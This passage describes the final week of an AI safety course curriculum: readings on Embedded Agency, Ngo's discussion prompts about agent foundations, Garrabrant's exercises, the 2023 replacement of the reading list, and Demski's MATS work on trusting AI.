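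The last week covered Embedded Agency, together with AI governance and careers. Ngo had doubted the value of agent foundations in 2018, and he let participants consider his old objection for themselves. He told them that people disagreed a lot about how relevant agent foundations was to systems based on deep learning. One prompt was to give the best examples of scientists who had cleared up a confusion by finding the right mathematics, and to say how hopeful those examples should make anyone about agent foundations. For their final project, participants could work on a set of Garrabrant's mathematical exercises.

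The organisers replaced this reading list in 2023. BlueDot Impact, which continued the course as AI Safety Fundamentals, has published audio versions of course readings, including the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues and *Embedded Agents*, the opening chapter of Embedded Agency.

Demski, who co-wrote Embedded Agency, supervises a group of newcomers working on agent foundations at MATS. His recent research is about when people can justifiably trust an AI, which continues the sequence's work on robust delegation.
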